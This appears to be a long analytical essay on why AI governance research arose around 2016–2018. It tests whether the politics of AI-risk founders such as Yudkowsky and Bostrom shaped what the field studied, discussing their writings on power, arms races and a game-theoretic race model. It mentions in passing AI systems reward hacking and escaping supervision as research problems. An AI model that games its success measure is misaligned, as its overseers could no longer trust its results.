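# The rise of AI governance research in 2016–2018 and what it shows about the influence of the field's founders

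## The political explanation and how the events of 2016–2018 can test it

AI governance is the study of the norms, institutions and policies under which people build and use artificial intelligence. It became a separate research subject between about 2016 and 2018, when groups at Yale, Oxford, Cambridge and New York University began to ask what would happen if companies or states raced to build advanced AI, who would control it, and how the companies that build it behave. By then a small circle had been writing about the long-term dangers of AI for about fifteen years, mostly about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend.

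One explanation for the late start of AI governance research is political. It holds that the founders of the study of AI risk were often libertarians or transhumanists, and therefore worried much more about machines disobeying than about the people who would control them. We can test this against the groups of 2016–2018 by finding out who in each group shifted its focus to the people who control AI.

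### The founders and the groups that came after

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It moved to California in the mid-2000s and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute first aimed to build a superhuman AI, but Yudkowsky began to worry in the early 2000s that such a system might destroy humanity, according to the philosopher Émile Torres in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. In 2002, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it might become. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in November 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the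 subject to a wide audience. At Cambridge, the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes AI as the centre's main topic.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety research tradition from its origins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that restated the tradition's concerns as five problems for engineers: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system gaming the measure of its own success), the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check, safe exploration, and behaviour in conditions unlike those of training. All five concern whether a system does what its designers want, and none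 concerns who the designers are or whether anyone can stop them. The founding statement of the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, has the same emphasis. According to the statement, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes, the site exists foremost because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilization has ever faced.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) defines transhumanism as the moral position that there is value in exploring ways of being beyond the human, with much longer lives, greater intelligence, or perhaps minds that run on computers. Libertarianism is the political position that individuals should be free to do as they wish with themselves and their property, and that the state should do little beyond protecting that freedom. Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, combined the two. It took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and its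 early principles included "spontaneous order", the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase for order that arises without a planner. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in Extropian circles, as Torres recounts in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. This connection is real but weak, because posting to a mailing list in one's twenties does not establish one's politics. Judging how libertarian the wider field was requires survey data.

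Between late 2015 and early 2019 these groups appeared:

- **December 2015:** Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announce OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco.
- **2016:** the Global Politics of AI Research Group starts at Yale around the political scientist Allan Dafoe.
- **October 2016:** the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opens at Cambridge.
- **2017:** the Governance of AI Program starts at Oxford, inside Bostrom's institute.
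- **November 2017:** Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launch the AI Now Institute at New York University.
- **2018:** Dafoe founds the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford as successor to the Yale and Oxford groups. It left the university in 2021.
- **Early 2019:** Jason Matheny founds the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington.

The dates for the Yale and Oxford groups come from GovAI, as the Oxford centre is now called. The groups on the list come from more than one field. AI Now grew out of AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias, surveillance and corporate decisions that nobody can contest. Several of the others drew staff or money from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. The groups share an interest in AI races and power concentration, two subjects that the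 engineers' list left out. An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build advanced AI first, which can lead them to cut back on safety. Power concentration occurs when a person, company or government uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check. Below, "political risks" refers to both.

### The explanation at full strength

According to the political-composition explanation, the politics of a field's members, especially its founders, determined which AI risks the field studied. Its best version covers both what the founders noticed and why their outlook lasted.

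A libertarian would regard the wealth of a company that builds a superintelligent machine as legitimate, because the company earned it through voluntary exchange, and would expect competitors to take its customers if it abused its position. A transhumanist would expect technology to supply most of what is worth having, such as a cure for ageing. Someone who holds both beliefs would see little danger in the machine's owner, who wants to sell these benefits. They would worry instead that the machine will not do as its owner asks, and would put a great deal of ingenuity into that problem while treating "aligned with whom?" as a detail. The founders need not have defended anyone's interests on purpose for this explanation to hold. They need only have seen the owner's power as a normal result of the market rather than as a danger.

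The second part of the explanation is that a young field recruits from the readers of its founding books. The founders sit on hiring panels and advise donors, who are often people who liked the books too. People who think private power is the main danger of AI either never apply or do not get the job, so the founders' habit of leaving out private power becomes normal across the profession. On this account, if trade unionists or antitrust lawyers with the same technical knowledge had founded the field in 2000, they would have begun with the owners of AI.

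Libertarians are known for distrusting concentrated state power, so a libertarian founder might have been the first to warn of a government with an obedient superintelligence. People also dispute which political camp worries about concentrated power. In the discussion under Richard Ngo's talk *third wave ai safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that people close to government find it hard to oppose the growth of state power. A reader replied that the American left's campaigns against large technology companies are about unaccountable power. To be definite, the political explanation must therefore be that libertarian founders would overlook *private* power, and silence about governments would need another cause.

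Concern about races or power can be instrumental or independent. A writer who discusses races at length may have only instrumental concern, caring about them only because a hurried laboratory is more likely to release a misaligned system. Independent concern means seeing races or power as harms even if AI systems do exactly what they are told. A libertarian who fears AI systems that disobey has good reason for instrumental concern, so finding it in an early text is only weak evidence against the political explanation.

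### Who argues it, or something near it

The oldest versions of the political explanation are psychological. In June 2016, Crawford called the fear of superhuman machines a distraction from discrimination that engineers were already building into algorithms, in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Crawford wrote, in a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang went further at the end of 2017, in an essay quoted by Salon (2017), writing that Silicon Valley capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Chiang argued that they imagined a machine that stops at nothing because their own companies stop at nothing. Cave (2020) makes a more historical link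 in *The Problem with Intelligence*, arguing that the habit of equating intelligence with dominance feeds the fear of superintelligence.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog had many readers in the AI-risk community, replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He points out that the idea came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and that the technology industry took it up later. This corrects Chiang but doesn't weaken the political-composition explanation, which was always about the founders rather than the billionaires. Alexander's stronger objection is that anyone who looks for resemblances between people and their fears will find them. He produces one for physicists and black holes and another for Watson, Crick and the double helix. This objection seems right, and it applies to every version of the political explanation.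 A likeness between a thinker's politics and worries, noticed afterwards, is very weak evidence until somebody says what would have looked different if the politics had been different.

The fear of disobedient machines is older than the field's founders and does not depend on libertarian politics. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 of "the dominance of the machine" as machines grew more capable. Wiener also distrusted unregulated industry, and in 1949 he had written to the head of the American car workers' union to warn of what automation would do to its members. A defender of the political explanation may fairly reply that Wiener worried about both machines and employers, and that the later founders lacked this combination.

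Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the best-known academic argument about the founders' ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that self-improving AI will transform the world), cosmism (which adds the settlement of space), rationalism (the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most). In their abstract, which appears on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page of Gebru's institute DAIR, they argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and "centralize power". According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025),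 they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres set out to explain why people try to build AGI, which does not explain why the people who feared AGI neglected governance. Nor is libertarianism one of the ideologies that the acronym TESCREAL stands for. Torres does come close to the political-composition explanation when quoting Bostrom's remark that catastrophes which leave humanity's long-term future intact are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". On such a scale, unaccountable companies look small. But Torres also observes that the same outlooks have produced "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want it as soon as possible, and that the two camps share a vision of the future but disagree about the probability of disaster. If one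 worldview is compatible with both, it cannot by itself have determined what its holders feared. The journalist Ozy Brennan makes a similar point in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, arguing that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts. On this view, whether people worry about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to drive humanity extinct within thirty years, whatever their philosophy. Brennan overstates this a little, because people's politics also affect which facts they find believable. Still, the argument offers a serious rival explanation, that the founders may have written about misalignment because they thought it both likely and fatal.

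Cremer and Kemp come nearest to the full explanation. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" on which Bostrom and others founded the study of existential risk, and which combines transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise the total amount of well-being). They write that such moral assumptions can distort which risks researchers prioritise. They also note the field's dependence on very rich donors and say it echoes the "Californian Ideology", a 1995 label for Silicon Valley's mixture of technological determinism and neoliberal economics. This is something like the libertarian element of the political explanation, though Cremer and Kemp attribute it to a cluster of ideas and not to any founder's politics. Their account also contains a difficulty for that explanation. Bostrom's later typology of existential risks includes a future in which humanity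 reaches technological maturity "in an irredeemably flawed manner", and a permanent dictatorship equipped with obedient AI would seem to qualify. The founding definition therefore allowed for power concentration, so if hardly anyone studied it, the definition was not the reason.

Cremer and Kemp's own positions are also evidence about the field they criticised. When they posted the first version in December 2021, Cremer was affiliated with Bostrom's institute and Kemp worked at the Cambridge centre. A founder-controlled field that completely excluded other outlooks would not have employed them. But other researchers shared their complaint. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which researchers drew up after a workshop of the same two institutes in May 2023, conceded that the field did not yet have the diversity of methods and perspectives it needed.

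In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues study how an outlook survives its founders. They describe a single community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and they look at four places where it forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they find that close networks and a common jargon give the community influence but also create a risk that everyone thinks alike. This is useful evidence for the second part of the explanation, which concerns succession. However, Ahmed and colleagues ask how the community maintains itself and don't address why its founders chose misalignment. They also describe a community that had grown large by 2022, with new money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried,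 and its habits may differ from those of a few dozen people in 2014.

The groups listed above cannot have been a response to critics such as Ahmed and colleagues and Gebru and Torres, since the one at Yale was running seven years before Gebru and Torres coined their acronym. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes AI safety as having widened in response to these critics, into technical AI governance among other things. That may be true of some recent work.

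*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) argues that AI safety leaves racism out of its scope because of its intellectual roots. Silva and Oduro derived three predictions from this claim and, unlike almost everyone else in this debate, said beforehand what results would refute each one. They then used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, by title and abstract. All three predictions held. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The procedure is worth copying, but some of the gap between safety and ethics papers follows from the sorting rule. Silva and Oduro put each paper in only one class and defined "ethics" as research on harms such as discrimination, so a paper chiefly about discrimination could not count as safety.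 A count of papers from 2020 onwards also cannot distinguish political causes from others that would produce the same pattern, such as what computer scientists learn in graduate school.

### Five predictions

The political-composition explanation yields five predictions about the years 2016–2018. In these predictions, an insider is someone who wrote about long-term AI risk, funded work on it or earned a salary for such work before 2016. A newcomer is someone who first did any of these things in 2016 or later. Updating means that an insider changes their view or research subject.

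1. **The founders' early writing omits power and races, or treats them as instrumental.** Pages of independent concern from before 2016 would count against the explanation. Their absence would support it only weakly, since anyone who thought misalignment the likeliest catastrophe would have written the same pages under any politics.
2. **Newcomers with other politics carry the change.** The people who made races and power into research subjects should be new, and they should differ politically from the founders. New people with the founders' politics would be a bad result for the explanation.
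3. **Insiders who stay do not change.** If politics fixed what the founders could see, the same people with the same politics should go on seeing it. This is the most exposed of the five, because a few clear cases of updating among founders and funders would be enough to sink the word "determined", though not the milder claim that politics tilted the field.
4. **Groups founded by people of other politics rank the risks differently from the start.** A centre whose founders never moved in libertarian or transhumanist circles should put power ahead of misalignment in its first documents. If it puts misalignment first as well, the founders' politics look less important.
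5. **The change is smaller where the founders control hiring and money.** Governance research should flourish at a distance from Bostrom and Yudkowsky and struggle near them.

### Updating or entry: the arithmetic

Simple head counts are a misleading way to judge whether newcomers or insiders brought about the change, because a growing field has more people of every kind. Economists face the same problem when they ask whether an industry became more productive because old firms improved or because better firms entered, and their solution also applies here.

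Suppose nobody leaves the field. Let s₀ be the share of the original members who work on political risks at the start, and s₁ the share of those same people who do so later. Let e be the fraction of the later field who are newcomers, and E₁ the share of newcomers who work on political risks. The later field is a mixture of stayers and newcomers, so its overall share is (1 − e)s₁ + eE₁. Subtracting s₀ and rearranging gives

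change in share = (s₁ − s₀) + e(E₁ − s₁)

The term s₁ − s₀ measures updating, and e(E₁ − s₁) measures entry. The entry term is the difference between the newcomers and the stayers, scaled by how many newcomers there are. Newcomers whose interests match the stayers' add nothing to it, however many there are.

Suppose a field has 20 people, 2 of whom work on political risks, so s₀ is 10%. Some years later it has 50 people, including all 20 originals. Five of the originals now work on political risks, so s₁ is 25%. Of the 30 newcomers, 15 do, so E₁ is 50%, and e is 30/50, or 0.6. The overall share has risen from 10% to 40% (20 of 50). Updating accounts for 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points of that increase, and entry for 0.6 × (50 − 25) = 15. A head count would make entry look much more important than updating, because 15 of the 18 additional people working on political risks are newcomers.

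The even split depends on comparing newcomers with the stayers' views after those views changed. If we instead use the stayers' original views, updating contributes (1 − e)(s₁ − s₀), or 6 points, and entry contributes e(E₁ − s₀), or 24. The total is 30 either way. Which comparison is fairer depends on why the stayers changed their minds. If a public event changed everyone's mind at once, the newcomers would have shifted too, and the first comparison attributes to them only the difference they made beyond that shift. If the stayers would have kept their old views and only the newcomers were different, the second comparison is a better guide to the effect of hiring the newcomers. If the newcomers persuaded the stayers, both methods count as updating some change that the newcomers caused.

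Departures would add a third term, because a field's average can also change when people with the old interests leave. In a field of a few dozen people, two or three resignations would noticeably change the average.

### Politics or training

Suppose entry does turn out to matter. The political explanation needs more than that, because newcomers may differ from founders in several ways at once. The founders were mostly philosophers, mathematicians and programmers, and a political scientist will tend to study states and firms under any politics. The same invented example can be taken one step further. Divide its 30 newcomers by training and by politics:

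| Newcomers (invented) | Non-libertarians on political risks | Libertarians on political risks |
|---|---|---|
| Social scientists | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Others | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

Within each kind of training, politics has no effect. The totals in the bottom row differ, 60% against 40%, because two thirds of the non-libertarians are social scientists and only one third of the libertarians are. In this imaginary field, replacing an institute's libertarian programmers with socialist programmers would make no difference, but hiring libertarian political scientists would.

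Real evidence that fit this pattern would weaken the political explanation but not refute it, because politics may influence which training people choose. If students who distrust private power are more likely to choose political science than computer science, then politics acts partly through training, and comparing only people with the same training hides that effect. The pattern would rule out the more direct claim that libertarians disregard power even when they have the same evidence and tools as others.

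Founders influenced the arrival of many newcomers, which the analysis so far ignores. They read the applications and decide whose project gets an office, and applicants have often come to the field through the founders' books. This influence can make the entry term misleading in two ways. If founders recruit people like themselves, newcomers will resemble stayers, and the entry term will be small because of the founders' choice. If founders change their minds and recruit political scientists, the entry term will be large, and a careless reader would attribute the change to the newcomers. That mistake would be easy to make about the Oxford programme of 2017. Its subject and many of its staff were new, but it began inside the institute that Bostrom had founded and still ran. For a group like that, one has to find out who proposed the new research and whether a founder could have refused it,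 as well as who did it.

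## What the founders wrote about power and arms races before 2016

More than ten years before the Yale group started, Yudkowsky and Bostrom each wrote about who would control a superintelligent machine. Their colleagues Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong later analyzed how a race to build one might go. If the political-composition explanation is right, these texts should omit the danger posed by powerful people, or mention it only because it makes misalignment more likely.

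### Yudkowsky on the programmers

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asks what goal programmers should give a superintelligence. He starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wanted a machine to estimate in the same way what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". It would act where those idealised wishes agreed and leave the choice open where they differed. Yudkowsky called this procedure an initial dynamic, because humankind's idealised wishes could include replacing it.

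Yudkowsky's essay lists seven motives for the proposal, three of which concern control: the programmers must avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind, they must give people no reason to fight over the machine's starting goal, and humankind must stay ultimately in charge. Programmers, he wrote, "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". When a reader suggested giving more weight to the wishes of wise and kind people, Yudkowsky objected that the programmers would then be defining wisdom and kindness, which he called "taking over the world by proxy". He refused to write in a bill of rights for the same reason. The programmers could switch the machine off but could not steer it. If the first procedure failed, they might try a second and a third, and he calculated that choosing among three options would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm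 of 3).

People often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers built an AI. His first reply was that they would probably fail in the same way as everyone else. Just as a machine trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces, al-Qaeda's machine might fill it with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He also thought well-meaning academic and corporate researchers were more likely to build an AI first.

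Yudkowsky then supposed that the terrorists were competent, and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They might ask what advice to give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. The only advice worth giving is advice that each side would want the other to follow, and Yudkowsky thought this led both sides to consult everyone's idealised wishes. He resolved to follow the same advice himself. The argument gives rival teams a reason to care less about coming second, though he admitted he did not know whether careful projects would still find something to fight over.

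The rule against hijacking is an example of independent concern, because Yudkowsky condemned programmers who take over the world even when the machine does exactly what they intend. He also wrote a 37-page essay about the question "aligned with whom?", which a founder of the field should have treated as a detail if the political explanation were right.

In the essay, a questioner who described himself as a pure libertarian worried that the majority's idealised wishes might coerce a minority. Yudkowsky answered that he used to be a libertarian who ruled out any effect on a person without that person's consent, but that he was no longer sure. He urged the questioner to go one step further and refuse to impose libertarianism on humankind. His reason was practical. A collective procedure can later decide to give every individual full independence, but a procedure that starts with separate individuals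 has no way of changing the rules between them. Yudkowsky therefore left the choice about libertarianism to everyone else, and if his earlier politics had any effect here, it made him more alert to domination.

The essay still offers some support for the political explanation. Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems and ranked choosing a goal second in difficulty. The hardest was building a machine that keeps any chosen goal without wiping out the human species. He argued that until someone solved that, the designer's wishes would make no difference to the outcome, and that arguing about them was "easy, fun, and distracting". On SL4, the mailing list where his circle met, he required anyone who wanted to argue about the kind of world the machine would create to donate to the Singularity Institute first: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass until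 the Singularity. Pointing out a problem was free. The rule applied to speculation about outcomes and did not mention ownership, but it would hardly have encouraged a political scientist who joined the list in 2004.

The powerful people in the essay are nearly all programmers, and it includes no board of directors or defence ministry that might tell them what to do. Their own professional ethics restrain them, as perhaps does a "Last Judge", whom they would appoint to review the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. These are weak safeguards against anyone who badly wants power.

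### Bostrom on the owners

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and how territory is allocated. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

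Bostrom favors a good singleton because it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers cannot. He lists arms races first, though the weapons he has in mind are mostly products of nanotechnology. He also lists extreme inequality, in which "a single state (or elite group, or an individual)" gains a decisive technological lead, for instance through superintelligence, and uses it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources. The technology in this scenario works as its owner wishes, so the concern does not depend on losing control of it. Bostrom was describing power concentration more than a decade before the governance groups appeared. By naming elite groups and individuals, he also included private power, which a libertarian founder might be expected to overlook.

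Bostrom proposed to prevent a private or national monopoly of power by first creating a global authority with the power to tax, an odd remedy if one thinks of him as a libertarian. He also saw the danger, writing that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Neighbours may overtake or invade a badly governed state, and its citizens can leave and can see that people elsewhere live better. None of these protections would exist under a bad singleton, and surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. Bostrom's note, only seven pages long in its journal version, does not explain how to get a good singleton and avoid a bad one. By contrast with his proposal, *The polarity problem*, a later draft paper, suggests that humans are less likely to lose control of their future in a world with several superintelligences than in a world with one.

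In a late 1998 message to the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom suggested that a singleton's goal might be to let humans and their successors pursue their own aims without coercion, which many libertarians could accept. He also reported that Yudkowsky expected the time after superintelligence arrived to take care of itself. Bostrom disagreed, because human choices made beforehand might decide which future came about. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* fits this report and shows that he changed his mind about whether the people who build a self-improving machine need to choose its purpose. He wrote that at sixteen he had thought it enough to build a powerful one and send it on its way, and that he did not admit the problem until he was twenty.

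### States in a race

Shulman, who worked at the Singularity Institute, wrote the first sustained treatment of races, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). Several writers had called for governments to slow AI down so that people would have time to make it safe. Enthusiasts for the Singularity had replied that such attempts would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

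Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison in an extended abstract. They start from the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems do AI research and greatly speed up progress. A rival a few months behind could then be many generations of technology behind. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Gaps this long would let a leader in AI disarm its nuclear-armed rivals and keep its monopoly. A government that foresaw this would have a strong incentive to push research forward and keep the most capable systems under its own control.

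Haste would make accidents more likely. Giving AI systems more computing power would speed up their work, but people would no longer be able to supervise them in detail. The states most optimistic about the risk would be the most willing to give up supervision for speed, so they would tend to take the lead. The winner would get most of the benefit, but a disaster would harm every country.

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from a treaty controlling AI than from one controlling nuclear weapons, but are less likely to achieve it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, while AI research needs skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every member state. Sanctions might also come too late, since a state that secretly broke the treaty could become strong enough to ignore them. Shulman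 and Armstrong did see one possible solution. An early AI system might give some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, and those powers could then enforce safety rules on everybody.

Most of this concern is instrumental. The paper's ethical discussion gives the accident "special attention since it threatens human extinction", which would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. But it adds that a national monopoly could also have permanent consequences, and that "permanent totalitarianism is one possibility". Here the paper treats monopoly as a danger in its own right, though only for a sentence or two. Its source was a chapter by Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, in a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan had brought the danger of total power into the field's literature as a danger from the state, the form of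 it that libertarians have always feared most.

The analysis leaves out companies. The first reader to comment on the abstract mentioned IBM and asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put the argument in mathematical form, with competing "teams" that could be companies or countries. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, Shulman worked on it while he was a research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute. Bostrom's institute published it, and Dafoe's 2018 governance research agenda cites it.

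Each team has a capability c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

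Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and write Δ for the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower is less capable by Δ, so to win it must go below the leader's safety level by more than Δ. Its choices are worth

- s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e;
- just under s − Δ if it cuts precautions far enough to win.

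The follower holds back as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader tried 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, while the leader's success would be worth nothing to it. So the follower would cut its precautions, the leader would respond by cutting its own, and both would keep cutting until the leader reached 0.3. The follower could then win only by giving up all precautions, which would make disaster certain and be no better for it than losing. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.6, because the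 follower gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from the leader's victory and could get no more than 0.3 by overtaking. The chance of disaster falls to 40%, though neither team has become more skilled. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can take every precaution.

In the general case, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability be a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, and increasing μ makes the race safer. With μ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

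| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams is safer in every case. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other conditions. At an enmity of 0.5, knowing everyone's is the safer of the two in the table. But with two teams at full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is 0% when teams know no capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A team that knows every capability cuts corners when a rival is close behind, while a team that knows only its own does so when it is weak, and weak teams become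 less likely to win as skill becomes more important.

For the same reason, adding teams can raise or lower the danger. It raises the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or when all teams know every team's capability. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the danger, because the winner will be weak only if every team is weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

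The paper's practical advice is to build trust between nations and groups, share discoveries, and encourage teams to merge. The paper measures bad results by the probability of an "AI-disaster", and a rival's successful AI never adds to that probability, however badly the rival might treat the losers. Fear of a rival appears in the model as enmity, and the only reason to reduce it is that it leads teams to cut corners. Merging teams makes the race safer on this measure, but it also leaves a single group in possession of the most powerful technology in the world, which anyone worried about concentration of power would want to count as a drawback.

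### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom returned to all of these subjects in *Superintelligence*. Most of the book is about controlling what a machine does, but the chapter on what he calls multipolar outcomes considers a world in which many parties have advanced AI and the machines obey them. He compares human workers with horses, whose numbers in America collapsed after engines took over their work. Cheap digital labour could push wages below what a person needs to live on, and people would then depend on income from capital, pensions or charity. This too is independent concern, and a strange thing for a libertarian to write, since the harm comes from ordinary competition between obedient machines and human workers.

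Near the end of the book, Bostrom returns to the race as he discusses strategy. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to his pages on collaboration, explains that rivals would find it easiest to agree early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, but that few people then think the subject important enough to negotiate about. An international project might also need almost impossible levels of security, perhaps near-total isolation from the world. Collaboration beforehand does not guarantee unity afterwards, and a fierce race could still end with one power in charge if a single project is likely to become dominant.

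For the early period, Bostrom recommended a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity", guided by widely shared moral aims. He thought it might begin as a voluntary commitment among researchers and later become law. A company could comply by adopting a windfall clause, under which its shareholders would keep profits up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and the rest would go to humanity. The company would still control the superintelligence itself, and Bostrom says much less about who could overrule its directors.

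### Whether the texts refute the explanation or support it

On the simplest reading, these texts refute the prediction. Yudkowsky objected to programmers who seize power with a working machine, Bostrom to an elite or an individual who does so, and Shulman and Armstrong to a permanent totalitarian state. These concerns are independent, and all date from 2011 or earlier. They show that the founders could see the danger of powerful owners. The founders' institutions also supported some of this work, since Shulman wrote about arms control while employed by the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded. A small share of the early field worked on political risks.

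The opposing reading is that the texts support the explanation because they treat power as secondary. Yudkowsky put the technical problem first and discouraged political speculation. Shulman and Armstrong wrote mostly about accidents and gave totalitarianism only a sentence or two. On this reading, the founders considered who would own AI but then returned to the problems that interested them.

That reading describes the texts fairly, but it assumes that politics determined which risk came first. If p is the probability that the first superintelligence is misaligned, and q the probability that its owner abuses it if it is not, then misalignment causes a catastrophe with probability p and abuse causes one with probability (1 − p)q. If p is 80% and q is 50%, these probabilities are 80% and 10%. If p is only 10%, they are 10% and 45%, so abuse becomes the more likely catastrophe. Even someone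 who distrusted private power enough to put q at 100% should worry more about misalignment if they thought it more likely than not and regarded the two catastrophes as equally bad. Yudkowsky plainly thought misalignment more likely than not in 2004, when he described the Earth as "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces". A trade unionist with the same estimate would have had the same reason to put the technical problem first, at least if work on it had some chance of success.

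This defence works less well for Shulman and Armstrong, who thought that people could very probably avoid an AI accident if they had plenty of time and made a careful, centralised effort. For them, the race created much of the danger. They considered an accident worse than tyranny because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. That judgement is longtermist and doesn't depend on one's view of markets.

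The political explanation holds up best when applied to companies. Before 2014 the dangerous parties in these texts are programmers, terrorists, states, unnamed elites and abstract teams. A private company that uses an obedient machine to escape everyone's control hardly appears, and when Bostrom wrote about a company in 2014, he discussed its profits. We would expect roughly this from writers who saw a company's power as a normal result of the market, but also from writers who had no such company to observe. In 2004 Yudkowsky knew of only a handful of AI projects that might even dabble in dangerous work, and Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that set out to build general AI, only in January 2014.

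## Oxford: from Bostrom's institute to the Centre for the Governance of AI

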